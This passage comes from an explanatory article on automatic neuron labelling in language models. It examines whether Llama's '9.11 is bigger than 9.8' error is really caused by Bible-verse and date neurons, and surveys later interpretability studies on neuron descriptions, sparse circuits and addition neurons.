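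The labels came from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which applied an improved version of OpenAI's method to all 458,752 neurons in the model's MLP layers, at a cost of about 5 cents per neuron. These layers process each token separately. Each neuron received separate labels for its strongest positive and strongest negative activations, and some of the pairings were odd. For example, one neuron's most negative activations come from text about the Pacific Northwest, while its most positive ones include references to the East Coast.

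For each neuron, a language model suggested 25 labels, and a second model chose the one that best predicted activations on other text. The chosen labels scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for labels written by people. Transluce's labels had an advantage, because the program had selected them using the same kind of score. The figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the model, the scoring program and the mix of text all differed.

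### Why a corrected answer does not confirm the label

Suppose the "Bible verse" neurons actually respond to any two whole numbers joined by punctuation. Bible references could easily fill their top-activating text, but the neurons would also respond to software versions and section numbers, where 9.11 also comes after 9.8. Suppressing them would correct the answer even though the label was too narrow.

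Choi and colleagues describe a limitation that makes this kind of mistake more likely. They based their labels on the strongest activations, but found that a model's behaviour sometimes depends on weaker ones that the labels may not describe. For example, a neuron could respond strongly to Bible verses and moderately to "9.11" for an unrelated reason.

A choice between two answers can also flip easily. If a model gave "9.11" a score of 5.2 and "9.8" a score of 5.0, for example, switching off any group of neurons that lowered the first score by 0.3 without affecting the second would correct the answer, whatever those neurons respond to. An experimenter therefore needs to know how often other groups of the same size also correct the answer.

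A stronger test would use the labels to predict which comparisons should change. No month has 311 days and no chapter of the Bible has 311 verses, so the labels give little reason to expect that suppressing the neurons would affect the comparison of 9.8 and 9.311. If suppressing them helped just as much there, the neurons would probably represent something broader than verses and dates.

### What later studies found about the same mistake

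No later study appears to have tested the Bible and date neurons directly, but several suggest that these neurons are at most part of the explanation.

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) examined the same version of Llama and found that the mistake depends on the prompt's format. The model always chose 9.11 in one format and never in another. Copying the output of the attention step in layer 10 from the working prompt into the failing one corrected the answer, and copying it the other way caused the mistake. Both prompts contained the same numbers, so a link between 9.11 and Bible verses can't fully explain the mistake unless the format also changes how active the Bible-verse neurons are.

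Sandoval also tested the model on other pairs of numbers. It correctly answered that 8.7 is bigger than 8.12, although verse 12 comes after verse 7 and 12 August comes after 7 August. A general confusion with verses or dates should have caused a mistake here too. 9.11 may still be a special case because of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In another experiment, Sandoval selected the eight neurons whose activations were highest in the failing format relative to the working one. Shifting them towards their values in the working format never corrected the answer. Most had nearly the same activations in both formats, so the shift was too small to be a strong test.

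These results need independent confirmation, because the preprint contradicts itself. It describes a question-and-answer format as failing in one passage and working in another. In the introduction, the repair needs all 32 attention heads in the layer, but in later sections any eight even-numbered heads are enough. The 1,000 trials per format also repeated one question at a setting that largely removes randomness, so they provide much less evidence than 1,000 different questions would.

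*Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, a blog post based on about 15 hours of research, found a different problem in Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT. The model could answer questions such as "Is 9.11 > 9.8?" only with "Yes" or "No". It was right 100% of the time when the correct answer was yes. When the correct answer was no, it was right 15% of the time if the decimals had different lengths and 5% if they had the same length. The model was mainly biased towards "Yes". Reading the numbers as Bible verses can't explain the mistakes with decimals of equal length, because 9.3 comes before 9.8 both as a verse and as a number.

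Switching off 50 of the 9,216 neurons in Gemma's last MLP layer considerably improved its accuracy at comparing numbers, including on questions that weren't used to choose the neurons. The blog post chose them by how much they pushed the model towards wrong answers, without using labels. Gemma is a different model, so this result doesn't refute Transluce's explanation for Llama. But it shows that suppressing neurons can correct number comparisons without anyone knowing what the neurons respond to.

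The post also found that the right answer appeared more reliably in Gemma's layers than in its output. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports the same gap when models compare numbers written in different notations. Simple classifiers could read the correct answer from the models' internal activations fairly accurately, but the models answered correctly only 50 to 70% of the time.

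*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, gives a simpler explanation for the original mistake. Models often receive 9.11 as the tokens "9", "." and "11", so they may compare "11" with the last token of the other number. The Bible neurons could still play a role, because comparing verse references also requires comparing the parts separately. But "numbers with separate parts" would then be a better label for them than "Bible verses".

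### How researchers label neurons in 2026

OpenAI's basic approach is still influential. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) calls it seminal. In November 2026, the website Neuronpedia (2026) listed 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. Newer tools differ mainly in what they use a label to predict.

In one test from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model reads a feature's label and ten excerpts, and has to find the five that activated that feature. The other five strongly activated different features, so the model can't succeed only by telling striking text from ordinary text. But the test still uses only strong activations.

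*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) asks a judge which of two labels better explains an activating passage. A label can list several themes and wins if any of them fits. This is fair to polysemantic neurons, but a label isn't penalized for including incorrect themes. The rule would probably fail a test by Oikarinen and colleagues, who made labels too broad and checked whether their scores fell.

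Other researchers now label both what activates neurons and how those neurons affect the output. *ADAG* (2026) gives each group of neurons one description of the input that activates it and another of the words it promotes or suppresses. A language model then uses the second description to predict the group's effect on possible next words, on a scale from −10 to 10. The labelling program in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reads up to 100 examples of Llama's top predictions before and after a group is removed, then describes the effect of removal separately from the kind of text involved. For the 9.11 mistake, such descriptions would separate "responds to Bible verses" from "makes 9.11 more likely".

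Some experiments also have stricter controls. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compares every intervention with the same intervention on 12 random neurons from matching layers. The researchers wrote down their decision rules before each step and listed every change they made after seeing the data.

The clearest successes came from starting with a behaviour and looking for the neurons behind it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". When they set all but about 200 MLP neurons to their average values, the model's preference for the correct verb survived almost completely. When they set only those 200 to their average values, nearly all of the preference disappeared. Circuits built from sparse-autoencoder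 features were not noticeably smaller. In another task, the researchers found small sets of neurons that link a city to its state, and changing them altered the model's answer about the state capital.

Some groups of neurons in language models are as unexpected as those found in CLIP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes 28 neurons, out of 14,336 in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, that are important for addition. They form groups whose responses repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. A response that repeats every 10 numbers, for example, depends only on the last digit. Setting all 28 neurons to zero lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.6% to 23.6%.
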